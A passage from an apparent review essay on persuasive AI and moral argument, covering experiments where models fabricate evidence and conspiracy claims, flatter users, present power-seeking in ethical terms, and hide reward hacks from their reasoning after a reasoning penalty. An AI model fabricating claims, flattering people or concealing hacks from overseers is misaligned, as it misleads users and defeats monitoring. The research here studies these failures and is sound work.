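The trained models were all small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the pattern held for Qwen3-14B, the largest prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained. Larger models might lie less under the same reward because they can find more good arguments in the same file. They might also lie more skilfully. Wei and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. The test doesn't show where the tactics came from, but it suggests that greater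 capability doesn't stop models from using them.

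## How persuasive models win over real people

Wei and colleagues' prosecutor learned to invent confessions for a juror model that was told to believe the prosecutor's evidence. Real people have no such instructions, and they bring their own opinions and doubts. If they reward sound and even-handed reasons, training on their reactions should favour those reasons.

Simulated listeners may be a poor guide to what people reward. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with Americans and asked them after every message how much they agreed with the disputed claim. Among the 84 people whose beliefs they grouped, about half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a good deal early on and then drifted partly back. The study also had an ordinary language model play the listener, and a different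 language model scored how closely the conversations resembled human ones. The simulated conversations scored about 64 out of 100, compared with 80 for real ones, though scores given by a language model are only a rough measure.

### More claims, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

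The researchers compared eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more, and no other strategy did as well. Giving the model information about the person it was addressing added less than half a point on average.

Much of the difference came from how many checkable claims a model made. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22 claims per conversation and moved people 15.9 points, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 9.4 points. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

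As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it wasn't. One likely reason is that a model making more than 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

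Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method doesn't change the persuader's parameters, but it is the most direct evidence here of what rewarding models for changing people's beliefs would select for.

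The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Later experiments compared models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The models still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI, and the researchers restricted it to human message length and speed. These limits cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage disappeared.

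Listeners hardly noticed false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Even the vigilant listener that Sperber and colleagues describe can't check many of the claims she hears if there are 37 in 15 minutes.

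### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Evidence can also change beliefs that many psychologists had thought immune to it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand first reported in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was undiminished two months later. Their *Just the Facts* (2026) examines why these conversations work, using 2,193 new participants, all Americans who had named a theory they found convincing. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100 in one experiment. In another, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for talking about something unrelated.

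The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. The effect stayed about the same when they warned people that the AI would try to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. These comparisons could detect only differences of roughly half the effect or more. When the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

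Without facts, the AI relied on stories and feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. But sympathy for the victims is no reason to doubt that the attack was an inside job, so the result is weak evidence that people wouldn't respond to such appeals in a moral dispute, where other people's suffering is relevant.

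Because most of these theories are false, the side with the evidence was also the correct one. To separate the two, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10%.

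The table shows the first three experiments, which all used versions of GPT-4o. Belief changes are in points out of 100.

| Version of the model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Instructed to argue only with accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

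So the conversations did not have to be accurate to persuade people. The standard model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, although it made five times as many false claims when spreading them. Instructing the model to be accurate cut its power to mislead by nearly two-thirds, partly because it declined to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, where it often argued against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as effective as the standard model, partly because it picked suggestive facts and left out their context.

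Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted social media posts and said how likely they would be to share them. After debunking, the share of people who would publicly support the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four newer models tested, even though three of them had shifted private belief substantially. People seem to be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe, which gives some support to Elster's view that an audience restrains a speaker.

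### What people expect to persuade others

These results affect how to read Dönmez and Falenska's communicative-action study, because its crowdworkers were only guessing that GPT-3.5's replies would be more persuasive than successful human comments. Three US residents judged the replies to each of 100 Reddit posts.

On the forum, successful human comments had 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than unsuccessful ones, and 58% higher odds of expressing similarity with the poster. The models' replies did both less often than the successful comments. The raters still preferred GPT-3.5's replies, whether the human comment relied on knowledge or on expressions of trust. They also tended to pick the reply they agreed with, doing so in 37 of the 42 cases where they agreed with one reply more than the other.

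Expressions of understanding may improve a reply's ratings more than its ability to change beliefs. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform people rather than persuade them built much less rapport but reduced conspiracy beliefs just as well. A model trained on raters' judgments of which argument sounds more convincing may learn to open with "I understand your perspective", while one trained on measured belief change is more likely to learn to make many claims.

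### Training on arguments that worked

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of training changed a small model's effect on readers. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused fewer requests than the original. It still refused instructions to be persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate written arguments for a range of claims. Finally, they used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments for the same claim, making the model more likely to write like the argument that had shifted readers further.

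The 835 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a survey platform. Each read either neutral texts or short texts on ten political questions that one of these versions or GPT-4 had written and tailored to the reader's profile. Supervised fine-tuning increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

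I would not read much into either number. The first compares the model with one that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may come from recovering its ordinary ability to argue. The second comes from training on preference pairs drawn from the same collection of arguments as the supervised stage, which left little new to learn. GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. In a supplementary analysis that accounted for people's starting attitudes, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text and the preference-optimised model did worse than the supervised one, so both null results depend on the method of analysis.

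Hackenburg and colleagues had found nearly the opposite in 2025. Fine-tuning their open-source models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made them more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. Selecting replies by predicted belief change did make them more persuasive. Perhaps imitation mainly helps a model that argues badly, and a model that already argues competently gains more from information about how listeners react. Neither group trained a model with repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on people's reactions, so we still don't know whether real listeners would teach a model to fabricate as quickly as the simulated juror did.

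### Appeals fitted to the listener's values

A speaker can appeal to a principle that everyone affected could accept, or to whatever the listener already cares about. Psychologists call the second approach moral reframing. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) cites earlier work in which conservatives and moderates supported progressive economic policies more when the message invoked values such as patriotism, family or tradition.

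Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to label the values that people expressed in Reddit arguments from 2013 to 2015. Posters were less likely to change their minds when their expressed values still differed from the commenter's at the end of the exchange. A one-standard-deviation increase in this difference was associated with about 32% lower odds that the poster would change their mind, while differences in the opening exchange had no clear effect. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh suggest that successful commenters come to emphasise what the poster cares about. But they measured the poster's values over the whole conversation too, so persuaded posters may instead have started to echo the commenter.

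Experiments with models give moral reframing less support. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it as one of eight strategies in 2025, and it did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In their 2026 experiments, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. None of this work directly compared appeals to fairness with appeals to the listener's own values. The results suggest that both may matter less than supplying relevant facts, at least on public policy questions.

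People also seem open to more than one moral theory. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with either a chatbot that reasoned from fixed moral rules or a utilitarian one. Afterwards, the first group gave more weight to rules and the second gave more weight to consequences. The shifts were similar in size and still visible two weeks later. Both theories are impartial, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot arguing for favouritism would have been less persuasive.

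A persuader may not need a consistent principle. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to present itself as a neutral ethics coach while nudging people's moral ratings of an event. It had to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise ratings below it, without revealing this aim, so it could argue opposite sides of the same case with different people.

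### Listeners with a stake

Most of the listeners so far were paid volunteers in Britain or the United States who had little to gain or lose from the answer. In one 2026 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, which gave facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. People will evidently give up a little money for strangers when they hear concrete reasons to. The experiment did not test an appeal to self-interest, though, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

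When their own conduct is in question, though, people prefer a chatbot that endorses it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the second, 800 of them discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to endorse what they had done or did not. The endorsing chatbot left people more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or repair the situation. It also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. People rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

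Overall, these experiments don't show that human listeners favor impartial arguments. People with no stake in a question respond to many relevant claims, which a partial speaker can provide as easily as an impartial one. People with a stake prefer the speaker who takes their side, and chatbot users who ask who was right in a quarrel usually have a stake in it.

Collecting ratings from both sides of a dispute would not remove this preference. Suppose the tenant rates the chatbot's answer to her about the £600, and the landlord rates its answer to him. The model will earn its highest average rating by telling each that they are right, and will then fail the role-swap test. To avoid rewarding this, the trainer would have to show both the same answer.

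## Rewarding good moral argument and testing moral judgement

A trainer could reward arguments for their quality rather than for listeners' reactions, since listeners tend to prefer whoever takes their side. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in October 2026. They then tested the trained model's verdicts on moral questions it had never argued about. This is the most direct test so far of whether training a model to argue well changes its moral judgement.

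### A tournament between arguments

The researchers wanted dilemmas with no easy way out, because a model can do well on a weak dilemma by proposing a compromise. They had a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, search *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* for conflicts between two duties, and translate each conflict into logic. If P stands for the facts of the situation and D₁ and D₂ for the two duties, a checking program had to confirm that

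P ∧ D₁ is possible, P ∧ D₂ is possible, and P ∧ D₁ ∧ D₂ is impossible.

In the researchers' example, a man has no money and no legal way to feed his sister's starving child. He has a duty to take a loaf of bread and a duty not to steal, and he can obey either but not both. The version of this example in the larger model's instructions would fail the check because it lists the theft among the facts, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to obey. Of 185 candidate dilemmas, 156 passed. The check confirms only that the duties conflict, and has no way to represent that a child's life matters more than a loaf.

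The model in training was Gemma-4 4B, which is small by current standards. It received each dilemma five times, making 780 prompts in total, and each time had to resolve it strictly through one assigned theory: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics or social contract theory. The model could choose what to recommend but not which theory to argue from.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers and then acted as the judge of its own work. It compared all 28 possible pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it preferred a different answer the second time, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers turned these results into a strength *s* for each answer, using a formula for the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j*:

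P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1, which leaves room for ties. If it were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%. An answer's reward was its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its batch:

rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.3 × (lengthᵢ − average length) / (standard deviation of length)

The judge's instructions listed 15 qualities to consider, including whether the premises support the conclusion, whether the argument answers foreseeable objections and whether the audience would accept it. The list did not include whether the person who loses out could accept the recommendation. So the reward encouraged the model to argue well, but not to justify its recommendations to the people they affect.

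### What the reward favoured

A model that judges itself can learn only what it already recognises as good. To test what the model recognised before training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had it compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. When it picked the same winner regardless of which argument came first, it agreed with the crowd 78.5% of the time. The much larger Gemma-4 31B agreed only slightly more often, at 80.4%. Agreement was 93% where the crowd strongly preferred one argument and 55% where its preference was very slight. The reward therefore resembled people's judgements of how well a case is argued, but the crowdworkers did not rate whether the conclusions were right.

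The model's answers became more like rulings over two passes through the dilemmas. Its use of "must" and "should" increased by about one standard deviation, and the judge rewarded these words more than any other feature the researchers measured. Sentences became shorter and simpler. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while words such as "thus" became more common. An early answer about the death penalty included the reasoning that a person has unconditional worth because she is a rational agent who can give herself the moral law, while a late answer to the same prompt included the line "we must move beyond sentimentality".

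The change was much the same whichever theory the model had to use, and 86% of the measured features moved in the same direction under all five. Kantian vocabulary even declined when the model argued as a Kantian, from 21.9 to 18.9 words per thousand. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the model learned a tone of voice rather than a doctrine. They don't consider the tone dogmatic, because "may" and "might" also became more common overall.

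This is slight evidence against the argument link. People who expect arguing to make speakers fairer usually expect it to make them concede more to the other side, but the model used less concessive language. However, the researchers counted words and grammatical features, so we can't tell from their data whether the answers appealed more often to reasons that everyone could accept.

### Steadier verdicts that still favoured the narrator

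The researchers then gave the model three sets of moral questions unlike the ones it had trained on.

| What the test measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
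| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The model should give the same verdict whichever action is listed first, and training more than halved how often it failed to do so. The next three rows come from 1,391 everyday requests for advice. The second row is a role-swap test, and training made almost no difference to the results.

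Accepting the framing means answering within the terms the user sets, even when they are doubtful. If the tenant asks how to stop her landlord stealing from her, a model that accepts the framing suggests tactics without asking whether keeping £600 for faded paint is theft. Accepting the framing became more common. On the fables, the trained model did a little worse than the untrained one. Each fable had five possible morals, so guessing would have scored 20%.

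A model can become much steadier without becoming any fairer, because the two tests measure different faults. Suppose the tenant asks whether her landlord should (a) return the deposit or (b) keep it. The model answers "return it", and gives the same answer when she reverses the options. Then the landlord asks, and the model tells him to keep the money, again in either order. The model gets a perfect score for ignoring the order of the options, even though it sided with whoever was asking.

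De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sum this up as "consistency is not validity". A verdict is consistent if irrelevant changes don't change it, and valid if it is a sound judgement. Researchers often use consistency as a sign of validity because consistency is much easier to measure. The role-swap test, which the researchers count as a measure of validity, is a more demanding test of consistency, since a biased judge can pass it. Only the fables have an agreed right answer, and they test whether a model can see the point of a story, which is different from judging fairly between two people.

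Their explanation for the results is that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to reach them, and that the easiest way to do so is to take whatever the user has just said as a premise. They haven't tested this, but it fits how the training worked. A neutral narrator summarised each dilemma as settled fact, and none of the 780 prompts gave the model a reason to doubt the narrator's account.

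### What four examples could do instead

The researchers also tried putting four examples of good answers in an untrained model's prompt, which takes much less compute. When the examples were chosen to discourage the fault being measured, this method did better than the tournament on both measures. Verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and the model sided with both narrators in 26.8% of conflicts instead of 45.3%.

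They also had drawbacks. With the chosen examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies. It also labelled 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. Some of the improvement on the role-swap test could have a similar cause, since a model that finds fault with narrators more readily will side with both of them less often, whether or not it understands their dispute.

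Four examples picked at random cut order effects to 4.3%, which is also lower than after training, but the model then failed the role-swap test slightly more often (48.8%) and accepted the user's framing 81.4% of the time. Almost any demonstration of how to answer seems to make a model less sensitive to the order of options. If so, a trainer can learn very little about the model's moral judgement from that improvement.

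### How far the result reaches

The researchers trained each version of the model once. Besides the main version, they trained one on invented dilemmas instead of literary ones, and another in which the reward also shaped the model's private reasoning. These two failed the role-swap test more often than the main version, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points. Both differences are larger than the main version's 1.3-point improvement over the untrained model, which could therefore easily be due to chance in a single run. All three versions became less sensitive to order, but none clearly became less partial to the narrator.

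The figures on framing are less solid because the model scored its own replies. By its own scores, the untrained model accepted the user's framing in 5.2% of cases, but when the larger Gemma-4 31B scored the replies, the figure was 54.3%. Training made the problem worse by both sets of scores (Gemma's rose to 58.6%), but the two models clearly applied different standards for what counts as accepting the framing.

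Because the judge and the writer were the same model, training changed the judge as well. When it settled on a winner, it agreed with the crowd's ratings about as often as before. But swapping the order of the arguments changed its choice in 38.5% of comparisons, up from 29.9%. So the model became less steady when comparing arguments, even though its advice became steadier. The results might have been different with a separate, fixed judge or a larger model.

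The experiment is also a weaker test of Habermas's and Scanlon's views than it appears. They expect fairness to come from having to satisfy people with opposed interests, but this model had to satisfy only a judge with a checklist. No one affected by a recommendation could refuse it, and the judge never compared the model's answers across dilemmas. The results do count against the researchers' own starting premise that arguing well makes judging well more likely.

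### One course in ethics, three outcomes

The next gap is between the principles a model states and what it will do. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Endo trained three model families to reason from universal principles and then asked them to misbehave.

The method uses psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first stage want to avoid punishment, those at the third want approval, those at the fourth follow the law, and those at the sixth reason from universal principles such as justice and human dignity. Endo had GPT-4o write 50 dilemmas, paired each with an expert-approved stage-six answer, and trained the models to imitate those answers. A second round of training taught the models to prefer these answers to their own original ones.

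Two experts scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. To test behaviour, reviewers read responses to 40 requests, such as devising a plan to "eliminate human interference", that put the model in a role with permission to deceive. A response counted as deceptive if the model complied, and as non-deceptive if it refused or turned the request into something ethical.

| Model | Average moral stage, before → after | Deceptive responses, before → after |
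|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Japanese) | 4.7 → 6.0 | 62.5% → 12.5% |
| GPT-4o (English) | 4.9 → 6.0 | 45.0% → 22.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 5.1 → 5.6 | stayed high, 87.5% after |
| Llama3-3B | 5.0 → 5.8 | stayed high, 75.0% after |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 → 5.7 | 22.5% → 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 → 5.8 | 40.0% → 50.0% |

Every model learned to talk like a principled person. Even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B ended with the same stage score as Llama3-3B. But the stage scores barely predict the results in the last column. GPT-4o refused far more often after training, the Llama models went on deceiving, and the Qwen models deceived somewhat more. Endo reports that the Qwen models had learned to present manipulation and covert power-seeking as means to a higher ethical purpose.

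That last outcome is the most alarming but has the weakest evidence. Qwen3-32B's rise was six responses out of 40, which could well be chance (p = 0.22). The paper's example also isn't very sinister. When asked for a plan to gain as much power and influence as possible, the model proposed starting from universal ethical principles and working with humans to promote the ethical use of AI. Endo reads this as using ethical rhetoric to pursue power. It could also be a harmless reinterpretation of a bad request, which the scoring rules would count as non-deceptive. Nobody measured how often two reviewers agreed on such cases.

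The contrast between GPT-4o and Llama is harder to dismiss, but its cause is uncertain. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which probably adjusts all of a model's parameters, and trained the others with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The paper's preferred explanation is that this second method changed how the models talked but not how they behaved. GPT-4o had also written the answers that all the models learned from, so it may have learned from them more easily. A researcher would have to train every model the same way to separate these explanations.

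Despite those doubts, the Llama results are a clear case where the argument link holds but the conduct link fails. A letting agency's model would show the same pattern if it recognised fair wear and tear but still kept the £600.

### When the reward reaches the reasoning

If the agency's model wrote in its private reasoning that the fading was ordinary wear but that it would keep the money anyway, a trainer might want to penalise that sentence, hoping to prevent the act. Google avoids doing this, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why. In one small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacking, the broader category that includes judge hacking.

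Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while solutions that looked like hacks became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was very probably what made the model mention them less.

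The number of hacks the model admitted to may have fallen by only about a tenth, not by 61%. Suppose it hacked 100 times at the start, mentioning about 89 hacks and hiding 11. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, it hacked 126 times at the end, mentioning about 80 and hiding 46. The number of hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled. The model mostly said less about each hack, and left some out altogether.

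The model had corrected only its language, like the people Hume described. The shortcuts in Google's run weren't moral wrongs, and a penalty on selfish reasoning might have a different effect. But whatever the subject, if taking shortcuts earns reward and mentioning them reduces it, the model gets the most reward by taking them without mentioning them.

A model can learn to hide its hacks even when nobody penalises it for mentioning them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training openly available models on tasks with exploitable scoring. Some runs used a KL penalty, a common safeguard that discourages a model from drifting too far from how it originally wrote. In those runs, the models still learned to hack, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. One likely reason is that the original model wrote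 like an honest problem-solver, so keeping that style avoided the penalty.

Some models are also good at controlling their reasoning on request. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. This ability is a problem for testers who hope to check the judgement link by reading what a model thinks before it gives a verdict.

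De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had anticipated the problem and applied their reward only to the visible answers, not the private reasoning. The reasoning changed anyway, because the same parameters produce both. It shrank from 392 words to 265 while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078, and the overlap in wording between the two fell by 35%. In the version where the reward did apply to the reasoning, the reasoning became longer, but the model accepted the user's framing more often than the main version did, and neither version learned to question what the user told it.

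### Whether arguing changes the arguer

People who argue an assigned side come to believe it a little. If models do the same, training them to argue assigned sides could alter the judgement it was supposed to improve.

Carro and colleagues recorded the models' own opinions before running their October 2025 debates, so the models' sincere arguments can be compared with their insincere ones. GPT-5, the model that preferred the insincere arguments, rated them as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

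If this holds generally, rewarding models for the quality of their arguments could favour arguments they don't believe. Carro and colleagues compare this to human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt that the comparison applies to machines. A simpler possibility is that the unpopular side of a question takes more work to defend.

The models may have won more often when defending their own views because the judge, another model, already agreed with them, rather than because sincerity helped. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of the repeated debates, whichever model argued for it, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior opinions mattered a good deal. Models from different companies share many moral opinions, so a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view as well.

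They never asked the models for their opinions again after the debates, so the experiment can't show whether arguing changed those opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues did ask, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025). They paired models that disagreed about moral dilemmas or about whether to comply with a risky request, and had them debate for ten rounds. They asked each model which of two positions it held, before and after the debate. In a separate test, they had it choose what to do in a task where each option implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view about eating meat.

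| Model | Changed its stated view after debating | Changed its action after debating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

These changes are large and probably aren't random variation between answers. When GPT-5 researched political topics on the web instead of debating, it changed only 1.7% of its stated views, though on different questions. The table also shows that GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. In longer conversations, stated views settled early while actions kept changing.

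The changes don't look like the human effect, however. There were only two positions, so a model that changed its view had adopted the one it didn't start with. If it had been defending its original position, as the set-up suggests, then its opponent had persuaded it despite its own arguments. Geng and colleagues didn't separate the effect of a model's own arguments from that of its opponent's, but they did run a version in which one model used a set persuasion technique on the other. GPT-5 changed its mind in 61% to 73% of those conversations, depending on the technique, compared with 55% when it was debating, so arguing back may have made it somewhat harder to persuade. For the other three models, debating made little consistent difference.

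All of this happened within single conversations, with the debate still in the model's input. The best evidence on whether training lastingly changes a model's moral views again comes from the tournament between arguments, where the model argued equally often for five theories and adopted the style of none. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers examined how the model wrote under each theory, not which theory its own verdicts came to follow. They also point out that a model trained to argue for any assigned theory in the same confident tone could supply persuasive excuses for a verdict someone else had already chosen.

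Habits of conduct seem to carry over to new tasks more readily than doctrines do. The AI prosecutors that learned to invent evidence for a simulated juror also invented facts when selling a house. In the reward-hacking experiments with open models, learning to cheat on tasks led to serious misbehaviour in some unrelated tests, though not in all of them or at consistently high rates. A trainer who rewards persuasion only on harmless subjects, such as where to go on holiday, therefore can't assume that the effects will be limited to those subjects. The trained model also needs testing on subjects where the same habits would hurt someone, and on tasks where it has to act as well as talk.

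## Rewarding agreement among people who disagree

In De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament, nobody who stood to lose from the model's advice could reject it. Other systems reward wording that people on opposite sides accept. Because both sides see the same text, these systems can't simply tell each side that it is right. This comes closer to what Habermas and Scanlon proposed, although the systems still record only actual approval.

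### A statement for five people

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for small groups discussing British politics. It works like a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept.

About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes an opinion, averaging 65 words. One language model drafts candidate statements for the whole group. A second model, trained on people's preferences, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then uses these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election, counting every member's equally. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms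 included.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and nobody criticised or revised the statements in this experiment. The machine's statements were longer (126 words to the mediators' 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length.

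Another 155 people who had not taken part found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Keeping the writer's opinion out is a modest kind of impartiality, since a human mediator has views and can slip them into a statement. But these readers saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view, even though the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

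Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first one in 64% to 68% of comparisons. They might have liked it only because it came later, so the researchers tested 50 more groups, which ranked revisions that took the criticisms into account above revisions that ignored them.

### What happened to the minority

To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line running from disagreement to agreement with the proposal. If the majority's opinions are at 0 on this line and the minority's are at 1, the first statements averaged 0.29, which matches the minority's average share of the group (29%). The revised statements averaged 0.36, so they gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

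This measure doesn't distinguish between changing a proposal to accommodate the minority and only acknowledging the minority's worries. A statement could move towards the minority by changing what it proposes, or by adding two sympathetic sentences about those worries before proposing the same thing.

The participants' own opinions moved the other way, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A group that goes from a 4–1 split to 5–0 counts as less divided, whether the fifth person was convinced or just gave in. However, groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move further towards the majority, which is some evidence that the shift wasn't simply due to pressure.

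The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and opinion shifted in favor of people who weren't taking part. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. We would expect support to fall if agreement among participants tended to shift burdens onto people who were absent. But this analysis was exploratory, every group in the assembly used the machine, and participants gave up nothing by expressing a more generous view.

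### Approval without discussion

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that none of this is deliberation, because the participants never speak to one another. Sætra thinks much of the value of democratic discussion comes from the friction the machine removes, because disagreement and emotion help people see what others care about. The machine may find wording that everyone likes without resolving the underlying conflict. The researchers also didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand one another better.

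Tessler and colleagues did compare the machine with an unmediated exchange of views, in which agreement didn't rise. This doesn't answer Sætra's objection, because people in that condition also sat alone, reading and rating written opinions. Testing it would require comparing the machine with groups that talk to each other. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues also found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator, human or machine.

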